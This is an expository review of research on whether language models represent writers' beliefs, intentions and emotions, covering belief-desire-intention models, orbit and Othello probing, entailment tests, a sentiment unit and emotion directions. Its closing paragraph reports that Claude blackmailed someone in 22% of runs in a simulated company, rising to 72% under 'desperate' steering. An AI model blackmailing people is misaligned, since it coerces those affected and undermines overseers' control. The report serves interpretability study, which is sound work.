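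A better test is to give the model a familiar kind of writer on an unfamiliar subject. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic equations from invented agents, some more truthful than others. The test used new agents whose equations the model had seen for only some of the operators. When the training data included several agents with similar, high truthfulness, the model gave correct answers a higher probability the more truthful the new agent was. Without such a group, the results varied widely. It is as if someone's correct additions raised the probability the model gave to correct multiplications from her. A count of her correct additions alone couldn't have this effect, because something has to connect addition to multiplication.

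A text model predicts text from regularities among words, with no internal variable that represents the writer's state. An agent model infers a variable that represents the writer's beliefs, desires, intentions or abilities, and uses it to predict the text. There is more reason to say that the variable represents a writer if the model uses it to predict more kinds of text, and if it works better on subjects on which the model has never encountered that writer. These are matters of degree, and a model may be an agent model for one property and a text model for another.

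Yan and colleagues also found a task where the decomposition into weighted directions failed. They hid the characters of a long string of balanced brackets among random tokens. No short summary of the context is enough to predict such a sequence. Predicting a writer who is working towards a point over several pages may well be more like this task than the dice task.

### From beliefs and desires to text

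The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but don't want anything. For real writers, Andreas uses the Belief-Desire-Intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the current state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. From these the agent forms intentions about how to act. Some intentions are communicative, and acting on one of them produces an utterance. For a collection of texts, the process is:

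1. Draw an agent's beliefs and desires: (B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D).
2. Draw a communicative intention that fits them: I ~ p_intention(I | B, D).
3. Draw an utterance that carries out the intention: U ~ p_utterance(U | I).

A woman believes that the kettle she bought is faulty, and she wants her money back. She forms the intention to get the shop to refund her, and she writes a letter. The training data contain only the letter, U. Added up over all the agents and intentions that could have produced it, its probability is

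p(U) = Σ_{B,D,I} p_agent(B, D) p_intention(I | B, D) p_utterance(U | I).

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of utterances. He expects models to represent variables like the writer's beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) for the same reason they learn to represent grammatical structure without labels.

A person starts writing with something to say, but a model starts with no commitment to any particular beliefs, and each token it samples narrows down who might be writing. In the worked example, the probability of an A-type author is 1/3 before the first proposition. If the model happens to sample a proposition from A, the probability rises to 2/3, and later propositions tend to come from A too. Andreas imagines a model that has started a sentence about the best evidence on rutabagas and happens to sample the word "sentient". To continue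 plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with that rare and presumably false belief would believe.

Fitting p(U) well doesn't determine its three factors. A glowing review of a kettle might come from a customer who loved it and wants to help other buyers, or from someone who has never used it and wants to be paid by the manufacturer. If the two wrote the same reviews, we couldn't tell them apart however many reviews we had. Andreas suggests that, inside an agent, a belief is whatever carries a lot of information about the agent's past observations, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions. This is a sensible way to separate them in a robot whose sensors we can record, but most text doesn't record what the writer saw or did next.

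The process also simplifies how text gets written. Andreas notes that some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and that automated processes produce text that we can't describe as intentional at all. For example, a model can predict a server's error log by learning how the server behaves, so there is a hidden cause to infer, but that cause has no goals.

Collaboration causes a different problem, since the process gives each text one author. Suppose an A-type author writes the first half of an encyclopedia article and a B-type author writes the second. After five propositions from A, a model that assumes one author gives an A-type author a probability of 32/33. At the sixth proposition, the first from B, the probability of an O-type author rises to 1, and the model keeps giving propositions from A a probability of one half, although no more will come. A model trained on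 many such articles could learn to allow for a change of author, but it would then be inferring a sequence of authors.

Copying separates the person who chose the words from the person who posted them. A company writes a press release to sell a kettle, a news site reprints it to fill a page, and a critic quotes it to mock it. The sentences are the same each time, so only the surrounding text can show why they were used. If a passage occurs often enough in the training data, a model may also be able to continue it from memory, in which case its success is weak evidence that it has inferred anyone's intention.

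People who write with a chatbot's help fall somewhere in between. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) treats an author's style as a probability distribution that changes as the author uses the chatbot. At each step, the new style is a mixture of the author's old style, with weight 1 − α, and a term that depends on the style of a model shared by all authors, with weight α. If α is large for most people, style will become poorer evidence about who is writing. Writers' purposes may remain visible, because a customer who has a chatbot polish her letter still has to tell it that she wants a refund.

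Even when one person wrote the text for one purpose, models often fail to keep track of it. In a sample Andreas quotes, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Each sentence is grammatical, but no one with coherent beliefs would write both. According to Andreas, the model may never have inferred the relevant state, a failure of C1, or it may have inferred the state without using it, a failure of C2.

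He gives three reasons to expect such failures. One is the training data, because it is hard to learn a hidden variable without labels. In decades of work on inferring grammars from raw text, programs often learned the wrong structure. Annotating a few examples, sometimes only tens, helped a great deal, so he suggests labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. Models that receive the author's identity as an input are already easier to control, which he takes as some evidence for this approach.

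Another reason is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A person's full set of beliefs and desires would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models handled in 2022. Context windows are now far longer, which in principle removes much of this obstacle, but most documents still reveal only a little about their writers.

The last reason is limited computation. Working out what a person with given goals would say can require searching through many possible plans, and a network with a fixed number of layers does only a fixed amount of work per token. Many models now routinely write out intermediate steps to get around this limit, but Andreas points out that these steps use up context that could otherwise describe the agent.

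### Accurate prediction without the expected mechanism

Andreas's expectation that models will represent writers' states rests partly on the general idea that a system which predicts data well enough will recover the process that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on planetary orbits, where the process is known exactly. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from forces, and his laws also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's laws.

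The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies form a state that determines what happens next. To find out whether the transformer had learned to use this state, the researchers looked at how it generalised from a few examples of something new.

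They made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 inputs with the values of some simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. A copy that relied on the Newtonian state should give similar outputs for orbits in similar states. The copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different nonsensical formulas. Three depended on only one mass and did not include the distance. When applied to the predictions of a simple predictor with access to the true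 state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with Othello, a game in which players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. They trained models only on lists of moves, and the models nearly always predicted legal moves. The researchers then taught the models arbitrary new labels for positions and measured whether a model treated move lists that led to the same board alike, and whether it treated different boards differently. A perfect score on each measure is 1. The transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. An identical network with no training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the transformer any more likely to generalise by board.

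The pretrained transformer had still learned something useful about the board. When the task was to say which player had more tiles, and the models had much more data to learn from, it was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained transformer 75.4%. On the arbitrary labels, the pretrained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. It seemed to generalise from the part of the board that mattered for its next prediction.

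A model of writers might do the same. The delighted customer and the paid reviewer differ in what they believe and want, but if their next sentences would be much alike, separating them would do little to improve the model's immediate predictions. But two Othello boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones two turns later, so a model that plays legally throughout must keep some record of the difference. Likewise, the two reviewers may answer differently if a commenter asks how long the kettle lasted. The test with new labels shows which information a model generalises from, but the model may hold more information than that.

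Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test destroyed what it was meant to find. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. Across 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so force was much easier to read from the network's activations than from its inputs. After full retraining on the force task, the network's own predictions correlated at 0.05 with the true force. The retraining data had contained only one value for the mass of the star, and the retrained network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

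This is a fair objection to treating the five nonsensical formulas as a description of what the original network contained. But Internò and colleagues don't show that the network used force to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that if several descriptions of the state can be decoded, an ordinary probe can't show which one the model relies on.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific reason for the failure. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on a simpler version of the problem, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the positions during training. A transformer that saw the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions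 of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. One that saw only the last two positions encoded the forces better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. The transformer with the long context had learned something like Kepler's model, and the one with the short context something like Newton's. The Kepler-like model predicted better over long stretches because it was less sensitive to noise.

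A network may therefore learn a real regularity that predicts very well but isn't the mechanism researchers had in mind, and an ordinary choice such as context length can determine which one it learns. Like orbits, letters of complaint have a typical shape. They give the date of purchase, the fault, and the demand. A model could predict most of a letter from this shape without any variable for what the writer wants. Researchers could test for such a variable using letters whose shape and purpose differ, such as one that follows the usual pattern down to the last paragraph, but whose writer wants an apology and would send back a refund.

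## Recovering entailment by assuming that writers avoid redundancy

Unlike the writers in Andreas's encyclopedia, who write down whatever they happen to believe, real writers choose which of their beliefs to write down. Someone who knew how they chose might be able to work out from their text what its sentences mean. William Merrill, a computer scientist, and several co-authors tried to make this idea exact in three papers. The first relied only on people's tendency to assert what is true.

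### What assertions leave open

The unit tests in Bender and Koller's Java example contain clues to what the code does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner could get from the best possible clues of this kind. While building a representation of each expression, the learner may ask an oracle any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, is then given two representations and a context, and must always determine correctly whether the expressions have the same value there.

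This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner tries strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one equals the expression. It then stores that string's position in the order, so equal expressions get the same number.

Learning meaning can be impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden limit M that may be infinite. A function in these languages checks whether a number n is less than M. If M is infinite, the function returns "True" for every n the learner asks about. But the learner has to stop asking at some point, say at n = 500. It would have received the same answers if M had been 501, and in that language the function returns "False" from 501 onwards. So no learner can get both languages right.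 Merrill and colleagues add that the same problem would arise with an oracle for speakers' intentions.

The result depends heavily on requiring the learner to make no errors. A learner that could run the programs would also have to stop after finitely many runs, so the obstacle is as much finite evidence as having only text. If n never exceeded a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough to find M. The paper proves nothing about natural languages and leaves open what would happen if some errors were allowed.

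An appendix considers a case closer to ordinary text, which many people with different beliefs have written. Suppose the oracle returns "match" for two sentences if at least one author gives them the same truth value. It returns "match" if Ann and Bob both reject both sentences, and also if Ann rejects both but Bob accepts one. Even infinitely many questions wouldn't distinguish these cases. Knowing how often people write each sentence might make that possible, and Merrill's next paper uses such frequencies.

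### Writers who don't say what already follows

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, tried to recover entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

They assumed that writers follow principles of conversation that Grice proposed in 1975, which tell a speaker to be informative without saying too much. After writing x, a writer with beliefs w adds y with a probability

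P(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

I(y | x; w) is the information that y gives a reader who has already read x, and α is the weight the writer puts on informing the reader. The term c(y) is the effort of writing y, which could be measured by the sentence's length. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities of all the options, including stopping, are scaled to add up to one. The crucial assumption is that readers absorb everything they read. A sentence that follows from what they have already read therefore gives them no information, and the writer has no reason to write it.

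Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". The derivation goes as follows:

1. A writer who has written x can add y or stop. Neither gives the reader any information, so I = 0 for both.
2. Only the costs now matter, and they are the same for every writer. In a corpus by many writers, the ratio of adding y to stopping is therefore p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = exp(c(stop) − c(y)).
3. The cost of y is unknown, but repetition reveals it. Someone who has written y gains nothing by writing it again, so p(y, y) / p(y, stop) = exp(c(stop) − c(y)) as well.
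4. The two ratios are equal, so the following score is zero:

S(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / p(x, stop)] − log [p(y, y) / p(y, stop)].

For example, suppose that 5,000 texts in a corpus consist only of "I have two cats", and 5 go on to say "I have a cat". Another 20,000 consist only of "I have a cat", and 20 say it twice. Both ratios are 1/1,000, so S = 0. In the other direction, people with two cats have a reason to add "I have two cats" after "I have a cat", and perhaps 400 texts do so, for a ratio of 400/20,000, or 1/50. If "I have two cats" is also repeated at a rate of 1/1,000, then S = log 20, or about 3. The two directions therefore get different scores, calculated using only the probabilities of texts.

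The original theorem stated that S is zero only when x entails y. An erratum later corrected this, because S can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. For example, "I have nineteen cats" might follow "I have a cat". Hardly any cat owner could truthfully add this, but an owner who does have nineteen cats has a strong reason to say so. If one owner in a thousand has nineteen cats, and is a thousand times more likely to mention them than to repeat herself, the two effects roughly cancel and the second sentence looks redundant.

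This result assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, which no finite corpus provides, so it is compatible with the impossibility proof. Merrill and colleagues estimated that simple counting would need a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences to work for four-word sentences, which is roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷.

A language model might need less data because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. The researchers tested this on simulated writers who obeyed the assumptions exactly, in a world with three possible situations and seven sentences. A simple model that looked at three sentences at a time separated entailed pairs from the rest better than raw counts did. But they doubted that large models would do the same on real text, partly because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so training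 does little to make a model's estimate of p(y, y) accurate.

### The reversed test

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on twelve real models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, with 117 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of the sentence pairs came from four collections built by crowd workers, ranging from 2,490 to 392,702 pairs. The researchers also generated pairs from templates to test particular constructions.

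They measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the test ranks a random entailed pair ahead of a random non-entailed one, so guessing gives 50. The theory predicts lower scores for entailed pairs. In all four crowd-worked collections, entailed pairs tended to have higher scores instead, so the test as derived did worse than guessing. With its direction reversed, the test distinguished entailed pairs from others well above chance, though not perfectly.

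The constructions didn't all behave alike:

| Construction | First sentence | Entailed sentence | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Reversed |
| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | Original |
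| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | Mostly original |

Several checks suggest that the reversal isn't an artifact of the formula. It remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, which any theory would predict to be improbable. They also trained a small classifier that received only the four log probabilities in S and learned its own weights for them. These weights generally had the same signs as in the reversed test, but those on the two repetition terms were smaller in magnitude. On the crowdsourced collections, models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test.

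Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation. A sentence that follows from another often reuses its words, and language models tend to give higher probability to words they have just processed. The paper's baseline uses only sentence length, so it doesn't rule this out. The passives are some evidence against it, because "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each reuse one name from "Olivia saw Mia", but only the first follows. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could have produced the reversal, in which case it would be little evidence of how people write.

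### Why people say what already follows

Their preferred explanation is that people write more redundantly than the theory allows. To check, they took sets of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and an online question site, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They counted a case only if two automatic classifiers agreed on it and a manual check confirmed it. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections.

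Writers who avoided redundancy would produce far fewer redundant sentences. Merrill and colleagues conservatively assumed that such a writer always has an alternative sentence of the same length carrying 10 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The redundant sentence should then occur at most once in e¹⁰ times, or about once in 22,000, which they round to one in 100,000. Even in Wikipedia, the rate is about one in 400.

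Of the entailed sentences they found, 44.44% repeated something and 35.56% summarised or drew a conclusion. For example, one reviewer complains about a lemon in his beer and then insists it was a lemon, not an orange. Another lists what was wrong with some oysters and ends by saying he was fairly disappointed. His conclusion adds no facts, but it saves readers from working out his verdict.

Merrill and colleagues tried two changes to the imaginary writer. In the first, the writer repeats important sentences because readers sometimes miss them. If this explained why the test worked in reverse, writing x several times before y should restore the original direction, because the reader would almost certainly have taken x in. With five repetitions, the reversed test worked even better. But adding blank spaces instead gave much of the same improvement, so it probably came from the extra computation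 that a model performs on a longer input.

The second change is to let x make y easier to take in. If Δ(x, y) is the effort that x saves a reader of y, the score becomes

S(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is what the original theory predicts, zero for an entailed pair. If good explanations save readers a lot of effort, entailed conclusions can get high scores, as the models gave them. The account also implies that irrelevant material should lower the score by weakening the explanation. Adding "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France" did lower it in all the largest models, though results from smaller ones were inconsistent.

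This explanation is plausible for the oyster example, but it isn't yet much of a theory, because Merrill and colleagues don't measure the saved effort independently, and almost any pattern of scores would fit some choice of Δ. For the connectives, they suggest that "I saw James or Olivia" introduces somebody the reader couldn't have anticipated. They call their evidence weak and say that a fuller account should predict which constructions reverse.

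The imaginary writer is an example of a rational speech act model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. *Looking forward* (2025), an overview of linguistic theory, notes that such models don't capture every kind of pragmatic inference elegantly and often have many free parameters. It says that extending them to more natural data is a necessary next step.

*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a speaker who weighs the effort of a fuller utterance against the risk of being misunderstood, much like the writer who repeats important sentences. But the entailment test depends on the speaker's decision to leave out what the listener has already heard, and the model's equations don't include that decision.

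*Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) studies what readers infer from seemingly redundant statements. If a story mentions that Mary paid for her meal, a reader may wonder whether she usually doesn't, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. Not every reader draws such inferences, and earlier rational models didn't account for these differences between people. The new model predicts them better. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that large language models fail to draw these inferences, especially because they don't apply the norm against redundancy. None of these three works derives a new entailment test, so they don't repair the speaker model behind the original one.

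### Whose aim, and who inferred it

Despite the reversal, text may still carry information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues had also proved in 2022 that if the meanings of sentences affect the probabilities of texts at all, some test for entailment must exist, although they didn't identify the test or establish whether a computer could run it. The models' scores are consistent with this proof because they carry information about entailment, even though the researchers' theory of writers gave the wrong interpretation of it.

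The original test was attractive because it needed no labels, but researchers used labelled examples to correct the theory. The reversed test works only because they already knew which pairs were entailed and could see whether those pairs scored higher or lower. This gives the method more than text alone, but only slightly more, perhaps one yes-or-no fact for each construction. It resembles the toehold that Bender thought might let a learner get a lot out of text.

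The result is weaker evidence for the agent-model hypothesis. The test uses only a model's output probabilities, so it can't show whether the model has a variable for the writer's aim. A model could learn that restaurant reviews tend to end with a verdict and give "fairly disappointed" a high probability without representing anyone's wish to be understood. The derivation doesn't require such a variable either, because the researchers gave all its writers the same aim, though the writers' beliefs differ.

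Real writers' aims vary. Merrill and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the man with the lemon may be repeating himself to express frustration rather than to report facts. A recipe writer might repeat a warning in case some cooks skim. To interpret both repetitions correctly, a test would have to infer the writer's aim from the rest of the text, which Andreas claims language models sometimes do.

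## Sentiment and emotion in reviews and stories

Most reviewers make their attitude easy to find, so reviews are a convenient place to look for a representation of what a writer wants to convey. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a candidate for such a representation five years before Andreas proposed his hypothesis.

### A single unit for praise and complaint

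Their model was an LSTM, like the one Andreas trained on his encyclopedia, but its hidden state contained 4,096 numbers, called units, and it predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. It trained for about a month on the text of more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings.

The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the model and trained simple classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the final hidden state. One of the units the classifiers relied on corresponded directly to sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units scored 92.88%, so almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in that one unit.

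Radford and colleagues also had the model generate reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. At 1, the model praised a pair of trousers for the colour of their seams and recommended them. At −1, it complained that a package had arrived blank, with no barcode, and was a waste of money. The control was imperfect, since one negative sample opens with "Great little item". The researchers suggest this may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

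### The writer's attitude or the tone of the words

Andreas treats a collection of reviews as a real version of his encyclopedia. Customers disagree about whether a kettle is good, so their reviews contradict one another, but each review usually comes from one person who intends to express a positive or negative attitude. A star rating is fairly direct evidence of that intention, and the unit predicted ratings the model had never seen. Andreas counts this as evidence for C1 and the generated reviews as evidence for C2. He describes the intention as relatively low-level. On his reading, the unit represents the attitude a writer means to express, which may differ from the writer's real opinion, so it should have the same value for a delighted customer and a paid reviewer who express the same attitude.

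The unit may instead track how pleasant the recent words are. A review's tone usually matches the reviewer's attitude, but not always. Suppose a reviewer writes, "My brother-in-law calls this kettle ugly, overpriced rubbish. He has borrowed it twice." Most of the emotional words are negative, but the reviewer is recommending the kettle. The unit's value would be negative here if it tracks tone and positive if it represents the reviewer's attitude.

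Some of the paper's evidence supports the rival reading. Radford and colleagues say the unit estimates the *local* sentiment of a review, and they suspect that the model focuses on the last few sentences of a long document. An earlier classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases had scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the unit. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, a classifier that used phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%, slightly better than the 95.22% achieved with the model's whole hidden state. Words and short phrases seem to be enough to classify most of these reviews correctly.

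That comparison is a little unfair to the LSTM, because the phrase classifiers were trained on sentiment labels, whereas the LSTM learned to represent sentiment as a single quantity just by predicting the next byte. Radford and colleagues suggest that it did so because sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. But unpleasant words tend to follow unpleasant words, so sentiment would help with prediction even if the LSTM did not represent whose opinion the words express.

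The generated reviews don't settle the question either. When the unit was set to −1, the reviews described faults as well as using gloomy adjectives, as a dissatisfied customer would. But gloomy adjectives and descriptions of faults also occur together in the training data. A better test would be to change the unit while the model is writing a review that quotes someone else, and see whether the reviewer's opinion changes, the quoted person's, or both.

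### Emotion directions from stories

A much larger study comes from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's assistants. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of the work on another model and describes their method:

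1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The prompt told it never to use the name of the emotion or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers ran the stories through Claude and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
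3. For each emotion e, they calculated a direction v_e = (mean of h over stories about e) − (mean of h over all the stories).
4. They removed from every direction the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of these patterns to account for half the variance.

The resulting directions resemble a map of emotions that psychologists have drawn from people's ratings. The directions varied most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. For the 45 emotions with human ratings of pleasure, position on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings. Position on a second axis had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which are high for agitated emotions such as rage and low for quiet ones such as serenity.

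Hollowell applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google, and got correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. The arousal result held only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The pleasure result suggests that a model can learn this structure from predicting text, without being trained as an assistant.

None of this evidence concerns a writer's emotions, because the labels describe characters and a language model wrote every story by following instructions. C1 also covers agents mentioned in a text, so a representation of a character's grief would support it. But each story has one label for its whole length, so the directions might only reflect the vocabulary that goes with grief.

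### What averaged word vectors can do

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much information about a story could be recovered from its vocabulary alone. He used static word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that summarise which words a given word tends to appear near in a large body of text. Each word has one fixed vector, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story as the plain average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and doesn't require running a network on the story.

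Sofroniew and colleagues didn't release their stories, so Barenholtz used a smaller collection that another researcher had generated with the same prompt, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It covers 12 emotions and 100 topics, and 709 stories remained after texts that broke the rules, mostly by naming the emotion, were removed. Barenholtz held out a quarter of the topics for testing and made two kinds of direction. A *story* direction followed Anthropic's recipe on the remaining topics, with averaged word vectors in place of activations. A *word* direction used no stories, only the vector for a label such as "grief" minus the average vector for the other eleven labels.

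He scored the directions with AUC, which here is the probability that a direction ranks a random story about its own emotion above a random story about another emotion. Guessing gives 0.5. He also used the directions to pick each story's emotion from all twelve, where guessing is right 8.3% of the time.

| Static vectors | AUC, story directions | AUC, word directions | Correct choice of 12, story directions | Correct choice of 12, word directions |
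|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

The story directions beat the word directions by 0.07 to 0.09 (95% confidence intervals from 0.04 to 0.13), so the stories did add something. But the labels alone accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement over guessing in AUC, and more than half of it in choosing among the twelve emotions, even though the stories weren't supposed to contain those labels. A story without the word "grief" can still contain "funeral", "empty chair" and "black coat", which are close to "grief" in the vectors because people use them in the same passages.

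The result also holds for Reddit comments, which weren't written under a ban. On comments labeled for 27 emotions, the story-style directions scored between 0.79 and 0.82. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, the scores fell by only about 0.01.

Hollowell found much the same thing inside Gemma. Before its first layer, Gemma looks up a fixed vector for each token. Directions made from these vectors alone correlated at 0.48 with ratings of pleasure, compared with 0.72 after two-thirds of the layers. For arousal, the figures were 0.18 and 0.67. The token vectors seem to contain much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but the layers have to compute how agitated a character is.

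Barenholtz's result shows that a probe can succeed on these stories without any real representation of a character's feelings. This considerably weakens the decoding evidence for both the emotion directions and Radford's unit. The result is a lower bound on what word associations can do, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models do no more. He had no activations from Claude to compare on the same stories, so his figures don't show how much better a language model would do.

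He acknowledges that his method has limits. It averages word vectors, so it can't test the scenarios Sofroniew and colleagues also used, in which one quantity changed while the wording stayed nearly the same. For example, "She had petrol for three miles" differs from "She had petrol for three hundred miles" by one unemotional word, but only the first driver has reason to worry. His method also can't address what happens when researchers change a model's activations.

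### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied conversations. According to Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), they found that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The directions for the present speaker's emotion overlapped with those from the third-person stories.

The present speaker is the person whose turn it is. Suppose a furious customer is writing to a calm shop assistant. During the customer's message, a model of this kind would represent the present speaker as angry and the other as calm, and during the assistant's reply it would represent the reverse. A single measure of tone can't represent the two people's emotions separately. It might explain why an angry message continues angrily, but not why the reply is apologetic, unless the model has also learned a rule connecting one tone to the next.

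Barenholtz didn't test whether static vectors can assign emotions to speakers, but for one kind of example the answer follows from arithmetic. His representation of a text with n words is

s = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)/n,

where x_i is the vector for the i-th word. In one conversation Ann says "I'm furious" and Ben says "I'm sorry". In another they exchange lines. The two conversations contain the same words, so s is identical, and no probe on s could tell who is furious. A model that keeps track of the speakers could.

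Assigning an emotion to a speaker is therefore better evidence for an agent model than sentiment alone. A model that assigns an emotion to Ann and not to Ben is representing a person's state, at least in the limited sense that it treats the emotion as hers, rather than just the tone of the words.

A critic could still replace s with two averages, one for each speaker's words, which would distinguish Ann from Ben in the example above. These averages would do worse when one person's words reveal the other's feelings. If Ben says, "Take a deep breath. Nobody is going to take your house," his words sound calm but imply that Ann is frightened. The most informative test would therefore use conversations in which the frightened person either doesn't speak or doesn't say anything that sounds frightened.

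The overlap with the story directions is also useful evidence, because it suggests that the model reuses one variable in different tasks. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the same representations respond to the situations of a fictional character, a user and the model itself. But if the overlap were complete, the model would have a concept of anger but wouldn't represent who was angry. An agent model needs a shared representation to apply what it learned about angry characters to an angry customer, but it also has to represent whose anger it is so that it doesn't confuse the customer with the assistant.

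The 171 story directions supply only the shared part. Hollowell notes that such a direction doesn't specify which character has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the link between emotion and character might lie in combinations of directions, or in the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that a transformer uses when processing later ones.

Hollowell did find a possible trace of it in Gemma. He searched a large collection of ordinary text for the token that activated each direction most strongly. For 36 of the 171 emotions it was a digit, typically the one in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name in anonymised conversations. These emotions, among them embarrassment and gratitude, all concern how one person relates to another or appears to them. The digits may be an accident of how the collection hides names, rather than a sign that the model attaches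 the emotion to the person, because random directions peaked on numerals, punctuation and other such tokens even more often than the emotion directions did (66.0% against 51.5%).

It is also unclear whether Claude learned to separate speakers before or during post-training. A speaker in a conversation isn't always the writer, since a novelist writes both sides of a quarrel. In a chat log the two are usually the same, but Claude's post-training consisted largely of teaching it to play one side of such a log, the persona known as the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the directions from the post-trained Claude to its base model and found broadly similar activations, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral scenarios and 0.67 on challenging ones. This suggests that the emotion concepts come from ordinary text, although Hollowell points out that they assumed, without measuring it,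 that post-training had left the directions unchanged. The result doesn't establish that the separation of speakers also comes from ordinary text, and Hollowell's experiments on a base model didn't cover conversations between speakers.

### Changing the emotion

Radford and colleagues showed only that their unit changed what kind of review the model wrote, while Sofroniew and colleagues changed how Claude acted. In a simulated company, Claude could blackmail someone, and did so in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered Claude towards the "desperate" direction and away from "calm". Steering the other way reduced it to 0%.

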